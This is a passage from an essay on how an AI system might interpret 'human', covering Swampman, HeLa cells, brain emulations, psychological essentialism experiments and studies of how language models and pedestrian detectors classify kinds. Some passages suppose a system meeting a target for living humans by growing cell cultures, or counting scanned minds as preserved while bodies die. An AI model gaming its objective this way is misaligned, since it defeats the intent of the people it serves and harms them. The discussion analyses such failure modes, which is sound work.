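On the cluster reading, Swampman is as human as Davidson was, because he has every feature Davidson had a moment earlier. The ancestry reading excludes him because he has no parents.

Millikan argues that this reflects a real difference, not just a decision about words. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can reliably learn about the rest by observing some of them. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes and natural selection weeds out most harmful changes. Davidson belonged to the human species for the same sort of reason. He and the Swampman also form a tiny kind of their own, based on their identical inner structure. But it doesn't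 follow that the Swampman shares a kind with the rest of us, just as two people with a colleague in common aren't necessarily colleagues themselves.

Millikan accepts that we can infer from other humans that Davidson salivated, and so that the Swampman does too, but she denies that this puts him in the same kind as them. The inference works only because the story stipulates that he is an exact copy of Davidson, and no causal process connects his body with other human bodies. Physical likeness alone could not define a kind of "swamp people" either, because chance could produce a series of objects, each differing from the next by one molecule, that leads gradually from a swamp person to the Eiffel Tower.

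Millikan argues that the Swampman has no thoughts, because only a history of evolution and learning can give a brain the purpose of thinking. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of philosophical colleagues, the Swampman was their main reason for not accepting theories like Millikan's.

The ancestry reading has the more convincing argument about species, but it may not matter much to anyone deciding how to treat Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that formed by chance in a swamp and has no human ancestors. If he were bleeding, a doctor could treat him with the methods that work on everyone else. A system that used the ancestry reading to decide whom to rescue would not rescue him.

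### Have HeLa cells left the human species?

HeLa cells have no faces or bodies and can't converse, so a cluster learned from text or images would easily exclude them. An ancestry reading might include them, because every HeLa cell descends from Henrietta Lacks's cells through cell division, and she descended from the founding human population.

The biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed in 1991 that HeLa cells are no longer human. They classed the cells as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*, named partly after Stanley Gartler, the geneticist who first documented the cells' success. In Discover's *No Longer Human*, Van Valen explains that the cells live in a completely different environment from people, do not mate with them and evolve separately, and that separate evolution defines a species. The biologist Richard Strathmann independently reached a similar view and extended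 it to many other cancer cells that can live indefinitely in a dish.

Some biologists objected that HeLa's survival is artificial and has little to do with evolution in nature. Van Valen replied that modern corn also needs human help to survive. But he could not say how to classify the new species. A cell that lives only in a culture medium is not a primate in the usual sense, but grouping it with other single-celled organisms would imply that the group had evolved twice, billions of years apart.

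The ancestry reading excludes HeLa if its line has split off, as Van Valen and Maiorana argue. If their critics are right that it has not, the reading includes every cell unless it also requires a human to be a whole organism. *Liminal Bioethics for Liminal Statuses* places cell lines between an organism and a body part, because they can live forever but have no life cycle.

Requiring both human ancestry and being an organism would probably exclude HeLa cells. If the cells are only tissue, they fail the second requirement, and if they are organisms, Van Valen's reasons for calling them a separate species are strong. But the second requirement has to be added, because a system that had learned only to trace descent would have no basis for limiting the category to whole organisms.

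### Is an emulated person human?

If a program can think, an emulation of a woman's brain would be a person, and perhaps the same person she was. It would not be human by ancestry, because it was never born, and it would lack nearly all the biological features in the cluster, including a body, growth and reproduction. The emulation would therefore count as human if "human" refers to a psychological kind but not if it refers to a biological one, even though both readings classify by underlying nature rather than appearance.

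Millikan's case against the Swampman does not apply to the emulation. The emulation would think like a human because someone had copied a human brain, so psychologists would have good reason to apply what they know about people to it. Copying is also a large part of what unites a species on her account, although organisms copy genes and engineers would copy a pattern of brain activity. Someone could therefore accept her theory of kinds and still put emulations and people in one psychological kind.

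The disagreement would matter a great deal if emulations existed, because a system that identified humans by ancestry could delete a million emulations without counting any deaths. If it used personhood instead, it could scan everyone's brain, let the bodies die and count everyone as preserved. Philosophers who think that copying a mind preserves the person might agree, but Olson would say that everyone had died.

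### Is the kind reading safer?

People who want an AI system to protect them have a reason to prefer a natural-kind reading based on ancestry, because a robot can easily imitate human looks and speech but cannot acquire human parents. This reading would also include gene-edited descendants, whom a cluster learned from photographs would leave out.

A purely biological condition can admit things that almost nobody would want in place of people. For example, cell cultures could satisfy the condition of being alive, descending from humans and having human DNA. Laboratories check cultures for contamination with tests that identify the species a cell came from. *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells* describes one that distinguishes human DNA from that of nine other animals. Such a test would correctly classify a culture of human skin cells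 as human, in the sense that hair is human, but the noun is narrower than the adjective, so a dish of skin cells is not "a human".

A system that missed this distinction could easily meet a target for the number of living humans by growing cells. Discover reports that Lacks's cells doubled in number each day. At that rate, a single cell would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 days, more than the number of people alive.

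Requiring a whole organism would exclude the cultures, but not the unconscious bodies. A patient in a permanent vegetative state has human parents, developed in a womb and has a normal human anatomy. Any purely biological condition that healthy adults meet and all such patients fail would also exclude some conscious people with similar injuries or illnesses. The only exception would be a condition that referred to the brain activity needed for consciousness, and that activity would matter only because of the mind it supports.

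A cluster learned from images would also include the unconscious bodies, so both readings share this weakness. Designers who use a cluster can give more weight to speech or movement, but they would then risk excluding people who are paralysed. On the kind reading, they cannot change who is human by adjusting weights. If the kind is biological, these patients belong to it whether or not that suits the designers' purpose.

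The designers could instead require both human ancestry and consciousness. This would exclude cell cultures and permanently unconscious bodies while keeping newborns, though they would have to make an exception for people under anaesthetic. It would also exclude the Swampman and every emulation, even if they were conscious. The designers would be choosing this combination for moral reasons, and nothing in the examples of ordinary people would give them grounds to prefer it to ancestry or consciousness alone.

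Whether it is worse for the concept to be too wide or too narrow also depends on the instruction. If a system must not kill humans, a concept that is too wide may only stop laboratories from throwing away old cell cultures, but one that is too narrow can let the system kill people. If the system must keep eight billion humans alive, a concept that is too wide is also dangerous, because the system can count non-humans in place of people.

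## Do people apply kind words by essence or by appearance?

Philosophers disagree about what makes something human, but a language model learns the word mostly from people who have never studied the question. The model may learn to apply the word as they do, whether they go by a hidden nature or by looks and behaviour. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements since the 1980s, often by asking about animals or substances whose appearance does not match what is inside them.

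### The belief in hidden essences

Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of certain categories share some underlying quality that makes them what they are. The psychologist Susan Gelman stresses in *Childhood Essentialism* that researchers who attribute this belief to people are making a claim about how people think, not about the world. Tigers may have no inner property that all of them share and nothing else has, even if almost everyone assumes they do. Gelman regards essentialism as a bias. For example, most Americans wrongly believe that two people of the same race are always more alike genetically than two people of different races.

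People can believe that something inside a dog makes it a dog without knowing what that something is, so researchers have to detect this belief in an essence indirectly. In one task, children hear about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. The experimenter asks whether it will prefer carrots or a banana. By age four or five, children tend to say carrots. They also tend to say that a dog would stop being a dog if someone took out everything inside it.

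An adult has told these children which category the animal belongs to. But when they have to classify something unfamiliar themselves, Gelman notes, they usually rely on obvious features such as shape. So they can classify a thing by its appearance even though they believe that something deeper determines its category.

### Animals that turn into other animals

In a transformation task, researchers change some features of a thing and ask whether it still belongs to its category. The psychologist Frank Keil used one in 1989 to ask children about animals altered to resemble another species, such as a raccoon made to look like a skunk. By seven or eight, according to Gelman, children judge that a raccoon can't become a skunk. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, mention another of Keil's examples, a horse painted with stripes to look like a zebra. Older children still called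 it a horse, while younger children changed their answer.

A horse painted with stripes keeps most of its features, so someone who classified animals by a broad cluster of features could also call it a horse. Lance Rips, another psychologist, published a harder test the same year. In one of his stories, toxic waste changes a birdlike creature until it looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has birdlike offspring. Participants rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Psychologists have often cited this result as evidence that people classify animals by essence rather than similarity.

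Hampton and colleagues noticed that when Rips asked what the creature was likely to be, the average ratings were near the middle of the scale. This could mean that everyone was unsure, or that some people were confident it was a bird and others were confident it was an insect. They wrote 16 similar stories and gave them to 32 students at Princeton, who used a scale from 1 (the original category) to 10 (the new one). After an accidental change, the average rating was 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for category. The category average combined ratings from 20 students who consistently kept the animals in their original category and 12 who consistently moved them to the new one.

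Two more experiments varied the questions. The table shows how students classified animals that had changed by accident. Students not counted in the last two columns followed no consistent pattern.

| What the students judged | Students | Kept the original category | Moved to the new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and category, either before or after the change | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Category only, either before or after | 32 | 8 | 19 |
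| Similarity, typicality and category, both before and after | 46 | 6 | 37 |
| The same, but with no information about offspring | 47 | 1 | 46 |

Hampton and colleagues suggest that asking about typicality and category together encouraged the first group of students to give different answers to the two questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the third experiment also answered both questions and nearly all of them reclassified the animals. The researchers had expected the opposite, since asking about the same animal before and after the change should have made people reluctant to say it had switched species. They could not explain the result, though they note that these students attended a different university and used a computer instead of a paper booklet.

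Even so, some students who moved an animal to a new category relied on more than its looks. Of the 12 who did so in the first experiment, 10 gave some reasons that went beyond appearance and behaviour. Hampton and colleagues think such students inferred that the animal's internal processes had changed along with its body. This reasoning resembles Boyd's view that membership of a kind depends partly on the mechanism behind the features. But in the second experiment, 9 of the 19 students who moved the animals mentioned only appearance and behaviour. Some may have been choosing the most useful name for something that looked and acted like an insect.

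### What a thing is for

Rose and Nichols propose in *Teleological Essentialism* that people think of an essence as a purpose. In their earlier work, participants read about a bee that had been surgically altered to look like a spider. Participants tended to call it a bee if it still did what they thought bees are for, such as pollinating flowers, and a spider if it now made webs and caught insects.

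For the new experiments, Rose and Nichols first asked 40 people what various things are for. Seventy-eight percent said vultures are for eating dead animals, and 63 percent said hummingbirds are for pollinating flowers. Other participants then read about scientists who reshaped and painted a vulture until it looked like a hummingbird. In one version it still ate only dead animals, and in the other it only pollinated flowers. Participants were much more likely to call it a hummingbird in the second version. Across all 372 participants, some of whom read about a mineral or a hot plate instead, the change of purpose accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain. Purpose also affected answers when the scientists had replaced all of a hummingbird's insides with a vulture's.

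Purpose is hard to separate from behaviour in these stories, because a bird that exists to pollinate flowers also spends its time visiting them, so a cluster theory that gave enough weight to behaviour would predict much the same answers. Rose and Nichols did not ask about humans. If people apply "human" in the same way, a machine that did what they think humans are for might count as human, whatever it was made of.

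### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

Putnam expected his readers to agree that the liquid on Twin Earth, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked 600 people online about either this case or a similar one involving gold or tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. Each person chose one of three statements, which in the water case were that the liquid is water, that it is not water, and that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it "is not truly water at all".

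For water, 54 percent chose the two-sense statement and 25 percent chose Putnam's answer. The two-sense statement was also the most popular choice for gold (68 percent) and tigers (42 percent). When the story said that the liquid did not even look like water, 81 percent answered that it was not water. Most people therefore gave some weight to appearance.

Tobia and colleagues also asked people to rate each half of the statement from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The 92 people who read about a substance or animal that looked the same as the real thing gave an average rating of 4.73 to the claim that it belonged to the kind in a sense, and 4.39 to the claim that in a sense it did not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

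The purpose of the classification also affected the answers. In another experiment, 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, read about genetically modified laboratory fish that looked and tasted exactly like salmon. They were more willing to call the fish salmon when the story concerned a farmers' market than when it concerned a science laboratory. Tobia and colleagues think the best explanation is that people have two separate tests for natural kinds, one based on underlying causes and the other on observable features. If so, the kind reading and the cluster reading each describe part of how people use kind words.

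They acknowledge that people might instead have a single test for water that combines composition with appearance, and that the Twin Earth liquid might fall near its boundary. Someone might similarly say that a man who is 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, although "tall" has only one meaning and he is just a borderline case.

*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) found no support for the idea that kind words have two meanings. Its 600 participants read about newly discovered samples that looked the same as a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and they answered one of three types of question. The results were consistent with the view that belonging to a kind depends only on underlying essence. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reports that an earlier experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja offered participants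 the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 percent chose it.

The wording may explain part of the disagreement. The two-sense statement that Tobia and colleagues used encourages people to think about what it "really means" to be water, which makes a subtle answer more attractive than a plain "yes and no". Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, also doubt that agreeing with such paired statements reveals a special kind of concept. In their three studies, they found that words that supposedly have only one test can produce the same pattern in a suitable story, and that context can change whether a word produces it. They think the flexible way people use language in general may explain the pattern better. They also cite a 2013 experiment that included a zoo zebra whose DNA turned out to be a donkey's. For natural kinds like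 this one, participants mostly rejected the statement that there was a sense in which the thing belonged to the kind.

### One theory for every kind word?

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a kind word sometimes refers to whatever its use traces back to and sometimes to whatever fits a description, depending on the conversation. Devitt and Porter object that ordinary speech doesn't seem to settle which meaning a speaker intends. "There is water in the Hoover Dam" is true on either meaning, so the speaker has no reason to choose between them. With a truly ambiguous word such as "bank", by contrast, people regularly use each meaning.

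Devitt and Porter also distrust experiments that ask people what a word refers to, since speaking a language well does not make someone an expert on reference. They preferred to have participants write sentences using the word. Their story used the word "catoblepas", which medieval researchers in the story gave to a bull-like animal with a very heavy head, scales on its back and poisonous breath. No such animal ever existed, but the researchers had seen wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. Catoblepas still live in Africa if the word refers to the animals that its use traces back to, but they never existed if it refers to whatever fits the description.

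Devitt and Porter had hoped this method would vindicate Kripke and Putnam, but they found evidence for both ways of fixing reference and concluded that no single theory is likely to fit every natural kind word. Some words may refer by description and some by their causal history, while others may have both kinds of meaning or a single meaning that combines the two.

They also found that participants contradicted each other and themselves. Similarly, in a 1996 experiment about Tibby, a cat that turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars, a significant number of people gave the same verdict on the statement that Tibby is a cat and the statement that she is not. Devitt and Porter infer that people do not really know how to use a word in such situations, and they blame experiments that rely on unfamiliar words or fantastical stories. This criticism applies to the stories about Twin Earth and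 about birds that turn into insects. "Human" is a familiar word, but asking whether the Swampman is human would be just as fantastical.

Experiments on everyday liquids avoid this problem. In 1994, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H2O various liquids contain. As Tobia and colleagues report, the average estimate was 91 percent for tea, which people don't normally call water, and 83 percent for salt water, which they do. So the amount of H2O alone does not determine what people call water. Defenders of essentialism reply that tea is mostly water too, and we call it "tea" because the more specific name is more useful.

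People also differ in how much they care about composition. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople and found that chemical composition mattered more to the chemists. It also describes a study in ten countries. Participants in India and Indonesia gave more essentialist answers than Americans about a story in which lemons come to resemble oranges after an explosion, but less essentialist answers about a liquid that was just like water except in its chemical structure. The same person may therefore be an essentialist about one kind and not about another.

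### Who counts as a "true human"?

None of these experiments tested whether people would call an exact duplicate, an emulation or an embryo human. The results for animals suggest that most people would call the Swampman, the accidental copy of a man, human because he looks and acts like one and has the same processes inside him. Someone who believed that a creature always remains what it was at birth might disagree, since the Swampman was never born. But only one of the 47 students who heard nothing about offspring consistently kept the changed animals in their original category, so that belief may be rare. People's judgments about an emulation are harder to predict, because it would act like a person without having a body.

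The philosopher Ben Phillips studied the word "human" directly, though he asked about moral character. In *'They're Not True Humans'*, he gave each of 413 participants one of four descriptions. The character was either Jim, a member of our species, or Xanthon, an alien, and was either a sadistic killer or someone who makes great sacrifices for others. Participants then rated how natural certain sentences sounded, from 1 (very weird) to 7 (very natural).

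One sentence called the character biologically human but not "a true human" in a deeper sense. It scored 4.41 for the evil Jim and 3.28 for the evil alien. Another denied that the character was biologically human but called him a true human. It scored 4.71 for the good alien and 3.43 for the good Jim. Phillips concludes that "human" has a moral sense as well as a biological one. The moral sense is based on neither ancestry nor appearance, so a kind alien could qualify however strange it looked. But the scores show only that people found the sentences fairly natural.

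The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that "true human" might mean "ideal human". Phillips tested this in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, where 204 participants compared Michael, who has never done anything wrong, with William, who tries to be good but has sometimes lied or cheated. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated Michael higher as an ideal human (75.7 to 56.3) but William higher as a true human (83.8 to 64.8), so the two phrases don't mean the same thing. But the instructions had told participants that on one way of thinking, some members of our species do not count as true humans, and without that prompt few people would doubt that Michael is human.

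### Human appearance and "subhuman" essence

People have also denied the humanity of real human beings. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith explains this by psychological essentialism. The Montreal Review's *Less Than Human* presents his argument that if appearance can mislead us about what something is, a being might look and behave exactly like a human without being one. *The Dehumanizing Imagination* (2021) describes how the Nazis thought about Jews in this way. They never denied that Jews looked human, but they believed this appearance hid a subhuman core.

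Like Kripke's example of reptiles that look exactly like tigers, this reasoning lets a hidden nature override every visible feature. The Nazis' conclusion was false because Jews have human ancestors, human anatomy and human minds, and so are human on any account that philosophers or biologists have proposed. But a person who believes in an essence without knowing what it is can always claim that someone lacks it, and human appearance and behaviour cannot disprove the claim. *Essentially Subhuman* reports that essentialist beliefs predicted how openly Americans dehumanised various foreign nationalities, although this correlation does not show that the beliefs caused the dehumanisation.

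Dehumanisers often seem to contradict themselves. In 1993, a mob in the Romanian village of Hadareni killed three Roma. Phillips quotes one of its members, Maria, who said it would have been better to burn "more of the people", and then said that Gypsies "are not really people". Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, argues that dehumanisers cannot avoid recognising that their victims are human, so they regard them as fully human and fully subhuman at the same time. Phillips thinks they may be using "human" in two senses, granting that their victims belong to the species while denying that they are human in the moral sense. Other writers think words like "subhuman" are only insults.

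Maria's own explanation supports Phillips's view, because she described the Roma as criminals who were always killing each other. The Nazi idea of a hidden subhuman core fits Smith's account better. A single explanation may not cover everyone who has talked this way.

### A mixture in the training text

Language models learn from text written by people who disagree about how to apply kind words and who change their own answers when the question or context changes. Most sentences about humans do not show these differences, just as the sentence about the Hoover Dam does not indicate which meaning of "water" a speaker intends.

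In less ordinary text, people apply "human" in different ways. A biologist may use it for a species, while someone praising a generous stranger may use it for a moral ideal. Science fiction has many creatures that look human but aren't, and old propaganda describes real people the same way. A model that learned to predict all of this text accurately would have learned several ways of applying the word and the contexts for each, without having to settle on one as the correct boundary.

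Small changes in wording can affect which test people use. Hampton and colleagues report that when the psychologist Charles Kalish asked people how typical a transformed animal was "biologically speaking", the gap between their judgements of typicality and category shrank or disappeared. A model that reproduced human usage could likewise classify an embryo or an emulation one way in a discussion of biology and another way in a discussion of whom we should care for. The graduate students who judged the salmon knew whether the fish were for a market or a laboratory, but an instruction to "preserve humans" may not make clear which use of the word the system's designers meant.

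## What do trained models go by when the usual features come apart?

The psychologists' stories about altered animals are mostly text, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. The answers show whether a system that has only read about animals classifies them by appearance or by something less visible. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and BLOOM, an open multilingual one, in this way. Both are far weaker than current models.

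They first repeated studies from seven earlier papers and counted how often each model gave the same answer as most people. A small version of GPT-3 matched people 75 percent of the time on one paper's stories about animals whose purpose had changed or stayed the same, but only 49 percent of the time on Frank Keil's altered animals. It did worst on stories about an animal that grows up with another species, giving the majority answer only 19 percent of the time in one paper's version and 7 percent in another's. These stories come closest to testing ancestry, since people usually expect the animal to take after its birth parents. When similar stories mentioned purpose, GPT-3 matched people about 70 percent of the time.

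### Purpose, material and appearance

Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories about four animals (a chicken, a cow, a worm and a bat), four non-living natural things, such as lightning and soil, and four artefacts, such as a bed and a microwave. They did not include humans. In each story, scientists try to turn one thing into another. For example, they try to turn a chicken into a worm, and the result looks like a chicken but lays no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. The model had to say whether the result was a chicken or a worm.

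The first experiment varied appearance and purpose independently, and the second varied appearance and material. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that a model called the result a new thing. A figure of 0.80 means a rise of 80 percentage points.

| Experiment | What changed | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Purpose | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| First | Appearance | 0.11 | 0.06 |
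| Second | Material | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Second | Appearance | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The third experiment varied purpose, material and appearance. For animals, purpose affected GPT-3's answers more than material did (by 0.59), and material affected them more than appearance did (by 0.14). For artefacts, the gaps were 0.74 and 0.14. For non-living natural things, purpose mattered only slightly more than material (0.07), but material mattered much more than appearance (0.43). In BLOOM's answers, purpose clearly mattered more than material only for artefacts (0.12), and Zhang and colleagues advise caution about BLOOM because so many of its answers were unclear.

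Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs. GPT-3 did not go by described appearance alone, but a cluster rule that gave purpose a large weight and looks a small one would produce the same pattern. The researchers answer a similar objection by pointing out that transformation tasks are the classic test of essentialism, and that a property which preserves a thing's identity through radical change is a good candidate for its essence. But a thing that keeps one heavily weighted feature through such a change will also pass a test of similarity.

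The wording may have weakened the effect of appearance too. Each story said the result "looked like" a chicken or some other thing, and people often use that phrase about things that are not what they seem. Zhang and colleagues instead think that naming the animal outright should have made its appearance count for more.

Even if GPT-3 treated purpose as an essence, purpose is the wrong essence for a biological kind. If scientists altered a chicken so that it decomposed organic matter, it would still be a chicken on an ancestry account, because it hatched from a hen's egg. A system that classified humans by purpose could exclude someone who no longer served the purpose it had learned to associate with humans.

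### Form and history

Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, tested whether an object's history affects what models call it. They used stories that psychologists had written about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In one, Jane ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick so that she can wipe up spilled water. John later finds the object and presses it against a spill. Other versions spoil one detail, such as by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. The model then rates from 1 to 7 how appropriate it is to call the object a mop.

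The table shows how far each spoiled detail lowered that rating, averaged over the three objects.

| Spoiled detail | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The object's form | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| How someone used it | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Why its maker made it | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| What its user wanted to do | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The stories also came with questions about what the object was for and whether it had worked. Across all the questions, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.67 for GPT-3 and 0.74 for Falcon-40B, an open model. Falcon-40B failed a second experiment, in which spoiling both the maker's reason and the user's aim should have lowered its ratings more than spoiling either alone.

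GPT-4 therefore named these objects mainly by their form, whereas GPT-3 had classified Zhang and colleagues' artefacts mainly by purpose. The two results are hard to compare because changing a mop's form also makes it worse at its purpose. A stick with plastic bags on the end, for example, is bad at mopping. We also can't infer from the small effect of history how much weight GPT-4 would give to human ancestry, because a mop's history is someone's reason for making it rather than its descent from parents.

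### Common features and defining features

Most people wear clothes and nearly all have human parents, but only the parentage is plausibly part of what makes them human. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether models distinguish features a thing has because of its kind from those that are merely common. They collected 208 sentences about objects, people and animals, and 84 people rated how true each was, from -3 to 3. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 with "because they are airplanes" added. "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same addition.

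Six older models did not reliably make this distinction. Their internal representations linked "airplanes" more closely to wings than to passengers, but across all the sentences the difference largely disappeared once Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each feature was. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, using the same questions they had asked people. GPT-4 made the distinction clearly, but GPT-3.5 barely did. Both were tested the same way, so the ability seems to have come with whatever made GPT-4 stronger. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was the newest model in the study, so later models can probably make the distinction too.

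A learner can know which features a kind usually has without knowing when to expect them. On Boyd's account, some mechanism keeps a kind's features together, so a learner should expect different features when that mechanism is damaged. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether language models adjust in this way, using ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3, open models whose training text is public. A model that had learned what makes airplanes fast should assign a higher probability to "red airplanes are fast" than to "airplanes with broken engines are fast". Across 199 category-feature pairs, the models ranked such sentences correctly 45 to 58 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and larger models did no better.

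Some of the difficulty comes from the training text. Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on stories about two invented categories, including "pezzdens", which are usually fast. Models trained on text that only repeated the plain rule raised the feature's probability in 3 percent of tests when given a reason for it. Models trained on text describing circumstances that strengthened or weakened the feature did so in 62 percent. A model trained mostly on flat statements such as "humans can talk" might therefore be slow to learn that an injury can take away someone's speech. But these experiments measured the probabilities the models assigned to certain words, and a model trained to answer questions may do better when asked directly.

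Researchers can also study a model's categories through the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) took these lists from more than 40 models for 1,049 words, such as "robin" and "chair", and sorted them into groups by similarity. The groups overlapped substantially with human categories such as birds and furniture, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Within a category, however, the representations hardly reflected which members people find most typical, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

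Shani and colleagues' result doesn't count against the cluster reading, on which membership depends on similarity to the examples. They did the sorting themselves, by the distance between representations, so their result can't show that models classify by anything except similarity. It shows only that similarity in a model's representations can differ from what people mean by a typical bird.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a closer match when the model worked from definitions. They gave the open model Llama 3 70B a few definitions paired with words, then a new definition, and examined how the model represented the concept just before naming it. Similarities between these representations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed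 representation. Shani and colleagues had also used fixed representations to measure typicality, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Xu and colleagues also included a false example, which paired a definition with a random word or string of letters. When Llama saw only that example and was then given the same definition, it copied the false label. The more correct examples of other concepts the researchers added, the more often it gave the right word. If "human" refers to a natural kind, a few mislabelled examples should likewise make no difference. But Llama had learned the right words before the experiment, so it was recalling a label it already knew rather than deciding where a new category ends.

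### Humans, animals and chatbots

Studies of whom models would save bear more directly on who counts. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, dilemmas in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one. The stories described each as having high or low cognitive capacity. When the two had equal capacity, every model said it would be equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had more, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two remained neutral. In an earlier study, 296 Americans had favoured the human in all of these cases.

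Yet in another set of dilemmas, the same models nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and they preferred humans more strongly than people did. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh cognitive capacity rather than species as such, and that the models assume humans have more of it unless told otherwise.

If that is right, the models give more weight to a psychological property than to a biological one. This doesn't show that they would call the clever chimpanzee human, because the stories stated which patient was the human. The stories also mentioned little besides cognitive capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that a different feature might have mattered just as much if the stories had emphasised it.

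Developers also train models in what to say about minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small models to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The models gave humans an average of 7.0, animals 4.0, chatbots 2.4 and themselves 2.2. A sample of 500 people gave chatbots nearly the same score, 2.6, but gave animals 6.3. Kim and colleagues attribute the models' low score for animals to safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious and seems to have also lowered their estimates of other minds. The same training could affect what a model says about a whole-brain emulation, since an emulation would also be a computer program. The model's answer might then reflect its developer's policy on chatbots more than what it learned from examples of people.

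A model's description of an embryo or fetus can change with its instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect slanted instructions, reports an example about abortion. With neutral instructions, a model listed when personhood or meaningful life begins as a question that divides people. When the instructions described the model as a respected member of a conservative Christian community, it wrote about supporting "mothers and unborn children", which takes one side of that question for granted. This is a single example and not a measurement, but a person who tested the model with only one set of instructions would get a misleading idea of where it draws the line.

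### Shortcuts in image recognition

An image system learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training pictures but not elsewhere. Suppose nearly every photograph labelled "human" shows someone upright on a pavement. A network could then learn to respond to tall, narrow shapes or to pavements, and the mistake would appear only when it was given a different kind of picture, such as one of someone lying in a field. Zhang and colleagues mention networks that classified a rotated stop sign as a dumbbell and a spider on a textured background as a manhole cover.

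Software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars has a similar weakness. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared several detectors on people in different postures and with different body parts hidden. Hiding the hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 5 for the eyes, ears and nose. The detectors therefore depended much more on legs than on faces, whereas a driver who saw a head above a parked car would know at once that someone was there.

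Some of those misses may have happened because a hidden leg gives the detector less evidence, rather than because the detector has an odd idea of what a person looks like. Posture is a better test because it can vary without hiding a leg. The detectors were also more likely to miss people with their legs together than people with their legs apart or bent. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* notes that people often stand with their legs together while waiting at a crossing.

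Newer systems still use surface features, though not always the same ones. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a detector that identifies people by how their clothing reflects different wavelengths of light, rather than by body shape. Posture should affect it much less, but a dressed mannequin would presumably trigger it and a naked person would not. In one crowded scene, it merged five people standing close together into a single detection.

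Other software also describes the people it finds. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) reports that its system's estimates of age and gender can depend on weak cues such as clothing, hairstyle and the surroundings. The system had more difficulty recognising rare features, including less common styles of clothing, because the training pictures contained fewer examples of them.

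Engineers build such detectors into machines that move among people. The powered wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) finds pedestrians with a standard detector that outputs only things it labels "person". The route planner then surrounds each one with an oval at least 1 metre long and 0.8 metres wide. Because the planner relies on this label, it would give a lifelike statue labelled "person" the same space as a real person, and it would not treat someone the detector missed as a pedestrian.

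When a model describes a picture in words, leaving out a label is not the same as rejecting it. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, showed 28,250 pictures to two models and asked for very short descriptions. Llama 3.2 Vision used the everyday category, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or a breed, for 60 percent of the pictures, and Molmo did so for 52 percent. When asked to answer as experts, the models used it for 54 and 49 percent, respectively. Describing a woman as "a nurse" doesn't imply that she isn't human, just as describing a dog as "a terrier" doesn't imply that it isn't a dog.

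### What could explain an answer

An essentialist answer may repeat what people write. Psychologists have discussed Keil's raccoon for decades, and a model trained on those discussions could reproduce the verdict without applying any test of its own. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that the surveys they used were in the models' training data. New stories, like the one about the chicken and the worm, prevent a model from copying an answer word for word. But people also write that animals in general keep their identity when their looks change, and a model could apply that lesson to a new animal. It would then have learned how people talk about kinds, but its own concept might still not refer to one.
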